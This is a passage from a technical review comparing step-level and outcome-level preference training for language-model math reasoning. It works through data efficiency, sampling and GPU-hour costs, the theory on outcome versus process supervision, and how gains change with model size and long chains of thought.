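Setlur and colleagues studied how far synthetic problems can improve a model. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro with a problem from GSM8K or MATH to write a similar new problem with a solution. They assumed the solutions were right and removed only duplicates, badly formatted answers and obvious failures. They then trained DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-2-7B on increasingly large sets of these problems and plotted test error against the number of problems.

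The baseline is supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-4 and Gemini solutions. Rejection fine-tuning uses the same problems but trains on the model's own solutions instead. The fine-tuned model attempts each problem 100 times, and the pretrained model then trains on up to four different correct attempts. For DeepSeekMath, this worked about as well as giving the baseline twice as many problems. Per-step DPO, which also uses wrong attempts, worked about as well as giving the baseline eight times as many. Per-step DPO is therefore about four times as data-efficient as rejection fine-tuning.

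The multiplier also makes the gain look larger than it is in accuracy. Under fine-tuning, the error fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-a}$, where $D$ is the number of problems and $a$ is about 0.15 on GSM8K and 0.05 on MATH. If a method lowers the error from $e_0$ to $e_1$ with the same problems, its multiplier is

$$m=\left(\frac{e_0}{e_1}\right)^{1/a}$$

The table applies this formula to two starting errors, chosen for illustration:

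| Training | Error on GSM8K | Error on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| equivalent of twice the problems | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| equivalent of eight times the problems | 22.0% | 54.1% |

In this example, an eight-fold multiplier corresponds to a gain of 8 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH, but the model's own correct solutions account for 3 of the points on GSM8K and 2 of those on MATH. The multiplier is also very sensitive to noise. On MATH the exponent $1/a$ is 20, so the multiplier would fall from 8 to 5.5 if the final error were one point above 54.1%, and rise to 11.6 if it were one point below.

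The experiment gives no usable multiplier for the data efficiency of per-step DPO over outcome-level DPO. Outcome-level DPO did not improve on the fine-tuned model even with a tuned $\beta$, and its error curve is nearly flat. More data would not bring a flat curve down to per-step DPO's error, so the ratio has no finite value. Setlur and colleagues plot the curves but state no multiplier for this comparison.

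A flat curve is also a reason to suspect that the baseline was weak. Setlur and colleagues note that DPO on randomly matched right and wrong solutions needs an extra loss term to work well, but they don't describe a run that used one. They did try matching each right solution with a wrong one worded very differently. This improved outcome-level DPO somewhat, though per-step DPO still did better. According to their appendix, the per-step pairs were matched in the same way, so this is the fairer of the two comparisons.

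### Which pairs the eight-fold figure describes

The eight-fold figure comes from the algorithm of Setlur and colleagues, which builds its pairs differently from Step-DPO. In the pen problem, Step-DPO compares only the two versions of step 3. The Setlur algorithm compares a complete correct solution with steps 1 to 3 of the wrong one, so the rejected side includes two correct steps and the chosen side continues to the final answer.

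The appendix leaves some doubt about this, because it refers to Hwang and colleagues' procedure, in which both sides of a pair start just before the wrong step. Either way, the chosen side runs to the final answer and the rejected side stops at the error. When Hwang and colleagues tested such pairs, the contrast between single steps accounted for at most a third of the pairs' lead over outcome-level pairs. The eight-fold figure is therefore weak evidence about Step-DPO's efficiency.

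Another experiment by Setlur and colleagues makes a better case for using information about steps. They kept the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions written by the model itself from 10,000 to 50,000. The gains levelled off, and on GSM8K the error eventually rose. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, which a check of the final answer cannot detect. To test this, they inserted misleading steps into correct solutions. A model trained on these altered solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had written the originals, and per-step DPO then improved its accuracy by more than 6%. They report no outcome-level DPO run from the same model, so outcome-level pairs might also have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

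### Ten thousand step-level pairs

Lai and colleagues report that 10,000 step-level pairs and fewer than 500 training updates raised the MATH accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 points. They compare each model with itself before preference training, so the gain includes any improvement that outcome-level pairs would also have produced. Their experiment with 5,000 pairs of each kind gives a rough idea of how large that improvement is. On the 72B model, step-level pairs added 2.4 points and outcome-level pairs added 0.8. On the 7B model, the gains were 1.0 and 0.2.

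The measured gain per pair was three to five times as large for step-level pairs as for outcome-level pairs, but these ratios are fragile because the outcome-level gains were only 0.8 points (40 test problems) at 72B and 0.2 points (10 problems) at 7B. Better tuning of the outcome-level runs could change the ratios a great deal. If it had added one point on each model, the ratio would have been 1.3 at 72B, and outcome-level pairs would have produced the larger gain at 7B.

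With 128 pairs per update, as in the 7B runs, 500 updates go through 10,000 pairs about six times. Training takes less compute because each output is only one step long, but the saving is smaller than the output length suggests, since the model still has to process the problem and all the earlier steps. The figure of 10,000 also excludes the attempts and GPT-4 labels used to build the pairs.

### Five thousand whole-solution pairs

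Small sets can also work without step-level pairs. In the experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues used a judge model's ratings to pick 5,000 of their 16,500 whole-solution pairs. Trained on these, Nemotron-8B scored within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached on hard math problems with the full set. Training on just 1,000 selected pairs raised the original model's scores by up to 2.3 points on hard problems and 2.0 on easier ones.

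The test sets are too small to separate these results further. The hard-problem score averages four sets, two of which, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have 30 problems each. Reliably solving one more AIME problem would raise the average by 0.8 points, more than the spread in scores between the 5,000-pair subsets and the full set.

The result also does not show that outcome labels alone are enough. The most reliable rating was for how well the steps follow from each other, so the selection used information about steps. Selection shortened training but did not reduce the work of preparing the data, because the judge had to score all 33,000 solutions five times each to find the best 5,000 pairs.

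A simpler explanation for why more pairs did not help is that Nemotron-8B may have had little left to gain in mathematics. When Lee and colleagues took the chosen solutions from increasingly strong models, accuracy on math problems hardly changed, and they suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too proficient to benefit. Pairs from a 7B and a 3B model, whose answers were not checked, worked about as well as checked pairs from DeepSeek-R1. If almost any reasonable set of pairs brings the model to the same accuracy, 5,000 pairs will match 16,500 however they are chosen. The missing run on 5,000 random pairs would test this.

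Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that step-level pairs are valuable because a small dataset of them is enough. Tu and colleagues' result also weakens it, since one round of outcome-level DPO on the MATH training problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 by 10 points. Lai and colleagues' set of 10,000 pairs is small, but many successful sets of whole solutions are small too.

### A theorem on outcome and process supervision

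These experiments leave open whether learning from final results inherently requires more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) address this question for reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They consider tasks with $H$ steps, where the data record either a reward for every step (process supervision) or only the total reward (outcome supervision). The data were produced by an old policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next step.

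Their method turns the second kind of data into the first. It looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, fills them in, and then applies any algorithm designed for step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated rewards $\hat r$ satisfy

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

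for any new policy $\pi$. Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of that policy, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected reward according to the estimates, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor.

The important quantity is the coverage measure $C_{\text{sa}}$, the largest factor by which the new policy makes any combination of situation and step more common than it was in the data. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the old policy chose at random, and the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. A new policy that always takes the better option makes each single choice twice as common, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$, but it makes the complete sequence of ten choices $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as common. Jia and colleagues prove that the amount of data outcome supervision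 needs grows with $C_{\text{sa}}$ rather than with the much larger factor for complete sequences, which had been the usual worry.

This is surprising because errors in the estimated rewards can cancel. If the estimate is too high at step 2 and too low by the same amount at step 7, the total is still correct. But when many attempts pass through the same situation, different beginnings combine with different endings. Errors that cancel in one combination then don't cancel in another, so the estimated total there doesn't match the actual one.

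The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover what the new policy does. Its claim that outcome supervision is no harder than step-level supervision holds only up to powers of $H$, the number of steps. The bound requires $n$ to grow with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for a ten-step solution. An eight-fold difference in data is far smaller than that, so the theorem does not rule it out.

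### What the theorem implies for DPO

Jia and colleagues extend the result to DPO on whole attempts. Their bound on the distance from the best policy has the same form, with an additional factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. However, the bound provides little reassurance for someone training a language model on mathematics, for several reasons.

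The advantage of $C_{\text{sa}}$ disappears for ordinary language models, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The situation before each token consists of all the text so far, so two solutions that open with different words never reach the same situation again. In the pen problem, "After Monday, 48 − 18 = 30 pens remain" and "On Monday evening it has 30" state the same fact but count as different situations. The coverage of the last step then equals the coverage of the whole solution, and the 2 in the example becomes 1,024. A trained model may treat the two sentences alike, but the theorem does not rely on that.

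The extra factor is also large. The theorem assumes that the probability of the better attempt being labeled as preferred depends on the difference in reward. For a right answer to be preferred 99% of the time, that difference must be about 4.6, which makes $e^{2V_{\max}}$ at least 9,800. When math labels come from an answer key, the right answer is always preferred, and no finite difference in reward gives a probability of 100%. The bound therefore can't predict how many pairs a real experiment needs.

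The theorem also describes the policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss, and it assumes that none of the policies it considers moves too far from the reference model. The collapsed DPO runs on Qwen2-7B may have broken both conditions. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcome labels. The failures of plain DPO are consistent with this, but the theorem does not compare DPO on outcome-level pairs with DPO on step-level pairs, so it cannot show which would do better after 10,000 pairs.

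Another of their results bears on labels from rollouts. If a learner receives the advantage of each step as its reward, meaning the change in the expected result, the best policy stays the same. If it receives the expected result itself, which earlier sections called $Q$, it can end up with a policy that falls short by a third of the maximum reward. For two steps after a shared prefix the choice makes no difference, because

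$$A(s^+)-A(s^-)=Q(s^+)-Q(s^-)$$

It can matter for methods that score steps from separate solutions, because a mediocre step in a promising solution may have a higher $Q$ than an excellent step in a difficult one.

### When missing step labels become expensive

Two follow-up papers, both co-authored by Xie, show where the near-equivalence ends. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that collect their own data. If a single distribution of situations and steps can cover everything that the candidate policies do, learning from outcome labels requires only about $H$ times as much data as learning from step labels. But they also construct two-step tasks, with rewards that depend on $d$ features, where a learner that sees step rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while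 the number needed with only total rewards grows exponentially with $d$.

For fixed datasets, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how much extra data outcome labels require in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. When the goal is a sum of step rewards, outcome labels require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while the known minimum with step labels is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For ten steps ($H = 10$), that is about ten times as much data. The extra factor arises even in a task with two options per step and no randomness in what each option leads to, so it comes entirely from replacing $H$ labels with one. The data requirement grows with $H$ in the same way when the labels are preferences between whole attempts, although the algorithm in that proof is not DPO.

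But a sum describes most math problems poorly, because a solution with nine of ten steps right usually still gives a wrong answer. Ren and Xie also analyze this case, in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does. It is like a lock with $H$ switches that opens only when all of them are in the right position. If someone reports on each switch, one attempt reveals the combination. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, nearly every attempt reveals almost nothing. Ren and Xie prove that, with only this outcome feedback, any method can need a number of attempts that grows as $2^H$. By their bound, coming within 1/8 of the best success rate can take at least 256 attempts for ten steps and about 260,000 for twenty.

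The models in the experiments above are rarely in this position, because they already solve many of their practice problems. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, 60% of attempts succeed, and outcome-level pairs are easy to find. At 70% per step, only 3% succeed. A step-level method has an advantage here because it can start from a partial solution. After five correct steps, 17% of continuations reach the right answer, so it finds a chosen output about six times as often. But it still needs a way to confirm that those five steps are correct, and rollouts do this poorly when most of them fail even from correct steps. In theory, then, step-level pairs have the largest advantage on long problems that the model seldom solves, provided that a person or a stronger model can check the steps.

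## Counting the sampling and labelling behind each pair

Two arms of an experiment can train on the same number of pairs and still differ widely in the sampling and labelling they require. An outcome-level pair needs two finished solutions and an answer key. A step-level pair also requires finding the faulty step, usually with more sampling or a stronger model, which the outcome-level arm may not have had.

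### The cost of one step-level pair

In Self-Explore, the method of Hwang and colleagues, the model writes four rollouts after each step of a wrong solution until it reaches a step after which all four fail. If the solution has six steps and the first wrong one is step 3, the model writes four rollouts after each of steps 1, 2 and 3, or 12 in total. These rollouts have five, four and three steps left to write, so together they contain 4 × (5 + 4 + 3) = 48 steps, as much text as eight whole solutions. The chosen side needs no extra sampling, because it is one of the successful rollouts after step 2.

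In general, with $r$ rollouts per step, $K$ steps of equal length and the first wrong step at position $w$, the cost in whole solutions is

$$\frac{r}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{w}(K-i)=\frac{r\,w\,(2K-w-1)}{2K}$$

The amount of text needed rises quickly with solution length. If the error is at step 30 of 60, finding it requires generating as much text as 89 whole solutions, each ten times as long as before. In theory, step-level pairs have their largest advantage on long problems, which are also where this kind of search needs the most text. Testing the middle step first and then repeatedly halving the range would require checking only about six positions, but one unlucky set of rollouts could send the search the wrong way.

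Setlur and colleagues take eight wrong solutions to each problem and sample five continuations after every step, including those after the error. For the six-step solution, this is equivalent to sampling 12.5 whole solutions, or 100 for all eight. That doubles the sampling, because they had already sampled 100 solutions per problem to find correct ones. They could have stopped at the first step after which all five continuations fail, since no later step can score lower. This would have reduced the sampling in the example to 10 whole solutions per pair.

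The table lists the main methods. Its fourth column shows how much sampling each pair needs beyond ordinary outcome-level sampling, measured in whole solutions for the six-step example.

| Method | Solutions sampled per problem | How it finds or scores steps | Extra sampling per pair | Help that an outcome-level arm may lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level DPO, Hwang and colleagues | 100 | not needed | 0 | none |
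| Self-Explore, Hwang and colleagues | 100 | 4 rollouts per step, up to the first wrong step | 8 | none |
| Per-step DPO, Setlur and colleagues | 100, with 8 wrong ones searched | 5 rollouts per step, all steps | 12.5 | none |
| Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues | no number given | a person or GPT-4 reads the solution | 0.7 per continuation tried | error location, sometimes a check of the chosen step |
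| Full-Step-DPO, Xu and colleagues | 32 for the reward model, 32 for the pairs | a reward model scores every step | 2 | a reward model built from Qwen2-7B |

Step-DPO needs the least sampling because GPT-4 or a person searches for the error. Full-Step-DPO needs few additional solutions per pair because the 32 it samples for each problem yield up to 16 pairs, but it also requires training a reward model and running it on every solution.

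### How much the search adds to the whole bill

Hwang and colleagues list the GPU-hours for each stage of their work with Mistral-7B:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Outcome-level DPO | Self-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| first fine-tuning | 1.3 | yes | yes |
| sampling 100 solutions per problem | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| fine-tuning on the right ones | 11.2 | yes | yes |
| rollouts to find the first wrong step | 2.7 | no | yes |
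| preference training | 20.0 | yes | yes |
| total | | 38.5 | 41.2 |

The rollouts add 45% to the sampling time but only 7% to the total. These hours are also consistent with the worked example, which has eight rollouts per pair. At 100 attempts for each of about 7,500 problems, the model wrote 750,000 solutions in six hours. (The paper gives 7.4 million, probably a slip by a factor of ten.) At that speed, the 2.7 hours of rollouts would be enough for about 340,000 whole solutions, or nearly nine for each of the 39,000 pairs that Hwang and colleagues searched.

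The search drops a wrong solution if no step in it makes all four rollouts fail, but with DeepSeekMath this removed only 254 of 38,872 pairs on GSM8K and 273 of 39,769 on MATH. The two arms therefore trained on nearly the same number of pairs.

### What an outcome-level arm could buy instead

With another 2.7 hours, the outcome-level arm could have sampled about 145 solutions per problem instead of 100. The extra samples could produce pairs for more problems, since a problem without a correct solution yields no pair. On MATH, Mistral-7B solved 73% of the training problems at least once in 100 attempts, and DeepSeekMath solved 82%. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, going from 100 to 145 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 77%, while easier problems would gain almost nothing.

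On GSM8K, wrong solutions are in short supply. DeepSeekMath solved 99% of the training problems at least once, but only 90% of them gave a pair, because it got many of the others right every time. More attempts would produce a few more wrong solutions, but Hwang and colleagues generally allowed at most eight pairs per problem, so most of the additional solutions would not be used in training. Another 45 attempts are therefore unlikely to have closed Self-Explore's lead of 2 to 4 points with DeepSeekMath.

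The arm could also use a larger pool to choose better pairs, but the benefit looks modest. When Tu and colleagues chose whole solutions by their step scores rather than by final answers alone, they gained only two to eight problems out of 500.

Generating a new round of pairs is more promising. Lanchantin and colleagues gained 5.2 points on MATH500 by refreshing their pairs, and Tu and colleagues gained 10 points with only eight sampled solutions per problem. Self-Explore's search uses 45 solutions per problem, enough for five rounds of that size. Dividing the same number of updates among the rounds would require no more training compute than before. These results come from other models and problems, and the gains would shrink once the model had learned most of what it could from the problems. Still, they make new pairs the most serious alternative to rollouts for the same compute.

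### More rollouts and better step labels

In the experiment described earlier, Hwang and colleagues saw no benefit from going from 4 to 32 rollouts per step. More rollouts should have helped if step-level training worked because of the compute behind it. Eight times as many rollouts would take more than 21.6 GPU-hours instead of 2.7, which is more than the preference training itself takes. The increase is more than eightfold because, with more rollouts, the search finds the first failing step later and has to test more steps.

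The result counts in favor of step-level pairs, because their advantage does not simply grow with the amount of sampling. But the experiment did not test fewer than four rollouts, and the first few rollouts both locate an error and supply a new correct ending for the chosen side of the pair. That new ending accounts for much of Self-Explore's gain.

Xu and colleagues tested how much sampling a process reward model needs. With 32 six-step solutions per problem and four rollouts after every step but the last, labeling each step by the success rate of its rollouts would require sampling the equivalent of 320 more whole solutions per problem. Building the training data from final answers alone, as Full-Step-DPO does, took 8.5 A100-hours (hours on one NVIDIA A100 GPU). They then used the reward model to choose the best of 15 answers from a trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B, and the chosen answers scored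 85.3% on GSM8K and 34.2% on MATH. Using more rollouts to build the reward model changed these scores by only about one point.

A one-point difference is not trivial here, because choosing among 15 answers added only about four points to the same model's single-answer scores of 81.4% and 30.5%. The test also measures how well the reward model selects finished answers. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the preference training with the costlier reward models, so the result does not directly show that cheap step scores are good enough for building or weighting pairs. Like the rollout experiment, though, it suggests that money spent on more accurate step labels brings little return.

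### GPT-4 labels as additional supervision

In Step-DPO, GPT-4 or a person marks the first error in a solution. This label adds mathematical knowledge that is in neither the answer key nor the model being trained. Step-DPO's lead over outcome-level DPO therefore combines the effects of placing the contrast at one step and using better-informed labels.

How much the labels help probably depends on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, GPT-4's corrections helped Mistral-7B only slightly more than the model's own rollouts did, so rollouts seem to be a good substitute there. Rollouts are less reliable on hard problems, so an annotator who understands the mathematics can add more.

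Full-Step-DPO does not use GPT-4's labels, but it may benefit from another model. Xu and colleagues call their reward model self-supervised, but they describe building it from the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, using solutions that Qwen2-7B generated. The step scores for their other three base models therefore came from a different model. Two of those three, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, were much weaker than Qwen2-7B on MATH. Full-Step-DPO had its largest leads over Step-DPO on these two, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from Qwen2-7B.

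The simplest way to make such comparisons fair is to give the outcome-level arm the same number of calls to the same labeler. GPT-4 could read the chosen solutions and reject those that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Both arms would then benefit from GPT-4's judgment, so the difference between their results would depend more on the kind of pair.

### Tree search against whole solutions at a similar budget

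Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, come closest to a comparison at equal compute. Like Chen and colleagues, they use Monte Carlo tree search, in which the model tries several candidates for each next step and scores them by the results they lead to. At each depth of the tree, they form a step-level pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates that continue the same partial solution.

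The paper compares this method with training on pairs of whole solutions, using enough solutions to match the search at what the paper calls a comparable compute budget. In both arms, the current model produced new pairs throughout training, and both used the answer key and the model's evaluation of its own work. The base model was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems.

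| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 75.9 | 28.9 |
| step-level pairs, all from the initial model | 79.9 | 31.9 |
| whole-solution pairs, refreshed | 79.7 | 32.9 |
| step-level pairs, refreshed | 80.7 | 32.2 |
| step-level pairs, refreshed, with worked solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 |

The model trained on refreshed step-level pairs scored 1.0 point higher on GSM8K (13 problems) and 0.7 points lower on MATH (35 problems) than the model trained on outcome-level pairs. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the problems, these gaps are 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors, so the two kinds of pair are effectively tied. Xie and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step-level pairs on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Step-level pairs did better on all four reported test sets, by about one point on three and by 11.7 points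 on the other.

Access to reference solutions mattered more than the kind of pair. When Xie and colleagues added these solutions to the search, the score on MATH rose by 2.5 points, or 125 problems, and the share of correct training signals rose from 81.2% to 97.9%. Their main results include no whole-solution run that also used the reference solutions, so comparing the best step-level score, 34.7%, with the whole-solution score, 32.9%, mostly measures the value of the reference solutions.

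The model also relied on the answer key to evaluate its own work. With an example answer in the prompt, it scored a correct MATH solution above an incorrect one 76.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it, which is no better than guessing.

The tie depends on what "comparable" means. The search runs for five rounds, with five candidates for the first step, three for each later step and at most four steps, so the model writes at most 70 candidate steps per problem, or about 18 four-step solutions. Yet the search takes two minutes per problem, or about 30 A100-days for one pass through the 24,000 training problems. In practice, the run stopped after about 30% of the problems, when accuracy leveled off. Hwang and colleagues' model wrote 100 solutions to a problem in about three GPU-seconds, a rate that would produce roughly 4,000 in two minutes. Their hardware and software were different,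 but most of the gap probably arises because a model can generate independent solutions in large batches, while a search must wait for scores before choosing the next branch.

An equal budget therefore means about 18 whole solutions per problem if measured in text, and possibly thousands if measured in GPU time. Xie and colleagues do not say which measure they used. If they used text, the whole-solution arm tied with tree search in a small fraction of the running time. They also report that accuracy on at least one of the science tests rose and fell in cycles during training, so the choice of checkpoint could explain a one-point difference in either direction.

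### A control at equal total cost

The other head-to-head comparisons on GSM8K and MATH described earlier do not report equalizing the sampling. A better test would fix the total GPU-hours, including rollouts and any scoring by a reward model, and run every arm with the same generation software. With Self-Explore's budget, it could have four arms:

- Step-level pairs: 100 solutions per problem before training, then rollouts to find the first wrong step.
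- More whole solutions: 145 per problem before training.
- Fresh whole solutions: 100 per problem before training and 45 from the partly trained model.
- Fresh step-level pairs: half of the solutions and rollouts before training and half from the partly trained model.

Comparing the two arms that sample only before training would show whether step-level pairs help more than additional solutions. Comparing the two fresh arms would show whether step-level pairs keep that advantage when the outcome-level arm uses its budget well. Without the fresh step-level arm, a win for fresh whole solutions could be due to the refreshing alone. All arms should use only the answer key as a label, include the likelihood term, and have their own search over $\beta$ and the learning rate. Repeating the test at a quarter and at four times the budget would show whether the ranking depends on the size of the budget.

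The experiment would not take much compute. At Hwang and colleagues' rates, trying five settings in each arm and training the best one twice more with new random seeds would take about 650 GPU-hours for a 7B model at the main budget. Setlur and colleagues estimate that replicating their study takes about 1,000 hours on clusters of eight H100 GPUs, or 8,000 GPU-hours.

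## Testing the gain on stronger models and larger datasets

Most of the experiments so far trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on at most a few tens of thousands of pairs. Someone choosing a method today may have a larger model, a model that is already better at mathematics, or more pairs. Each of these could change the gain from step-level training in a different way.

### Larger models

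Lai and colleagues applied Step-DPO to eight models. The table gives each gain in percentage points and, for MATH, as a share of the errors the model made beforehand. If accuracy rises from $a_0$ to $a_1$ percent, that share is

$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{100-a_0}$$

| Model | MATH, before | MATH, gain | Share of MATH errors removed | GSM8K, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 | +1.0 | 2.2% | +0.3 |
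| DeepSeekMath-7B, fine-tuned | 52.9 | +1.2 | 2.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B, fine-tuned | 54.9 | +2.0 | 4.4% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-57B, fine-tuned | 54.6 | +1.9 | 4.2% | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 56.9 | +2.6 | 6.0% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | +3.0 | 7.8% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL (7B) | 51.7 | +1.5 | 3.1% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | +1.4 | 4.6% | +1.6 |

Among the first six models, which Lai and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, the gain on MATH rises from about one point at 7B to about three at 72B. If training changes whether a model is right on 10% of the problems, the difference in gain between the two smallest and the two largest models is almost four standard errors.

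Larger models seem to gain more even when they start at about the same accuracy. Qwen2-7B, Qwen1.5-32B and Qwen2-57B started within 0.3 points of each other, but the two larger models gained about twice as much. Longer training cannot explain this, because the models above 30B trained for four epochs and the 7B models for eight.

Lai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves large models further below their potential than small ones. Their results for Qwen2-72B fit this explanation. They fine-tuned it on solutions written by DeepSeekMath, a much smaller model, and it reached 61.7%. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained from the same pretrained model, reached 69.4%. Better training could therefore have added at least 7.7 points, and Step-DPO added 3.0.

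The source of the pairs is another possible explanation. The method calls for each model to write its own steps, but Lai and colleagues describe a single set of 10,000 pairs. If all eight models trained on that set, some of them learned from text more like their own than others did.

These gains are measured against the model before preference training, so they do not show that step-level pairs beat outcome-level pairs. In the experiment with 5,000 pairs of each kind, step-level pairs had a larger lead at 72B than at 7B, but the difference between the two leads is only 1.3 standard errors, so it is still unclear whether the advantage grows with model size.

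### Models that are already better at mathematics

Step-DPO improved Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score on MATH by less than half as much as it improved the fine-tuned Qwen2-72B's. A smaller gain was likely because the Instruct model made fewer errors to begin with, but Step-DPO also removed a smaller share of its errors, 4.6% compared with 7.8%. On GSM8K, however, the Instruct model gained more. DeepSeekMath-RL, already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, gained slightly more on both benchmarks than the fine-tuned DeepSeekMath, so earlier reinforcement learning does not prevent a further gain.

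The Instruct model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. Its published MATH score was 59.7%, but Lai and colleagues obtained 69.4% with their own prompt. That 9.7-point difference is more than three times the largest gain from Step-DPO, so scores before and after training are comparable only if the prompt is the same.

Xu and colleagues tested Full-Step-DPO on two weaker and two stronger models of similar size:

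| Base model | MATH, before | Gain | Share of errors removed | GSM8K, before | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | +2.3 | 3.2% | 77.7 | +3.7 | 16.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | +2.4 | 3.6% | 78.5 | +3.5 | 16.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | +1.5 | 3.1% | 86.4 | +1.5 | 11.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | +1.5 | 3.3% | 88.3 | +1.0 | 8.5% |

The stronger models gained about a third fewer points on MATH, but the gains as a share of errors were almost the same for all four models. The stronger models thus gained less mainly because they had fewer errors left to fix.

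On GSM8K the share also falls, from about 16% to 10%. This decline is only 1.2 standard errors if training changes whether a model is right on 10% of the problems, so it could be due to chance. It could also be real, since a strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to fix. The reward model is another possible cause, because it came from Qwen2-7B and was less useful for training that model than for training the weaker ones.

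Step-DPO shows no such decline on the same four models. It improved MATH scores more for the two stronger models than for the two weaker ones, though unfamiliar training text may have limited the weaker models' gains.

The comparisons with equal numbers of step-level and outcome-level pairs show no clear trend either. On MATH, the step-level lead was smallest on the weakest model and largest on two models of middling accuracy. Xu and colleagues' outcome-level runs cannot be used to test for a trend because DPO damaged three of their four models.

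### Five thousand pairs or ten thousand

Lai and colleagues trained two of their models twice, once on 5,000 step-level pairs and once on the full set of 10,000. Qwen2-7B scored 55.8% on MATH with either set. Qwen2-72B scored 64.1% with 5,000 pairs and 64.7% with 10,000, a difference of 30 problems, or 1.3 standard errors. The first 5,000 pairs produced all of the measured gain at 7B and 2.4 of the 3.0 points at 72B. If both runs used the same number of epochs, the full set also doubled the number of updates, so more training did not help the 7B model either.

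They did not train an outcome-level model on 10,000 pairs, and that missing run matters more for choosing between the two kinds of pair. If the noise in outcome-level pairs averages out as the dataset grows, step-level pairs should lose some of their lead. Testing this requires training on several dataset sizes with each kind of pair, and a sound outcome-level baseline. Setlur and colleagues varied the number of problems for both kinds, but their outcome-level runs barely outperformed fine-tuning at any size.

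### Long chains of thought

The models in most of these experiments write a few steps and then an answer. Newer reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows a model that writes "wait" several times partway through an algebra problem and goes back to the original equation.

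Such corrections make the first wrong step less informative. In the pen problem, a reasoning model might take a third of 48, arrive at 28 dollars, reread the question and correct its answer to 40. Someone looking for the first wrong step would still mark step 3, although the model later corrected the error. If the final answer is wrong, the model may have fixed its first error and failed because of a later one. Rollouts suit these solutions better than judging whether each step is correct, because they measure whether the model can still recover. But when the model usually recovers, the differences between steps are small and harder to measure.

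In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) compared step-level and outcome-level training on long chains of thought. They fine-tuned three models on about 80,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and divided into steps by another DeepSeek model. Their main method adds a separate planning module, but they also ran DPO, Step-DPO and GRPO without it.

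For the step-level pairs, they took four positions in a solution to each problem and sampled candidates for the next step. Eight rollouts estimated each candidate's chance of success, $\hat g$. Two candidates became a pair if

$$\log \hat g(s^+)-\log \hat g(s^-)>0.4$$

which requires one success rate to be about 1.5 times the other. For the outcome-level pairs, they sampled four whole solutions per problem and labelled them by their final answers. Both arms collected new pairs in each of four rounds, using about 3,000 problems per round.

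| Base model | MATH500: DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | AIME 2024: DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 32.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Step-DPO outscored DPO by 1.1 to 8.3 points on MATH500 and by 10.2 to 12.5 points on AIME 2024, a high-school competition with 30 problems. The lead on MATH500 is well beyond chance for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even the largest lead on AIME is equivalent to fewer than four problems. Averaging eight answers per problem reduces the sampling noise on AIME, but all three models were tested on the same 30 problems, so their results are not independent.

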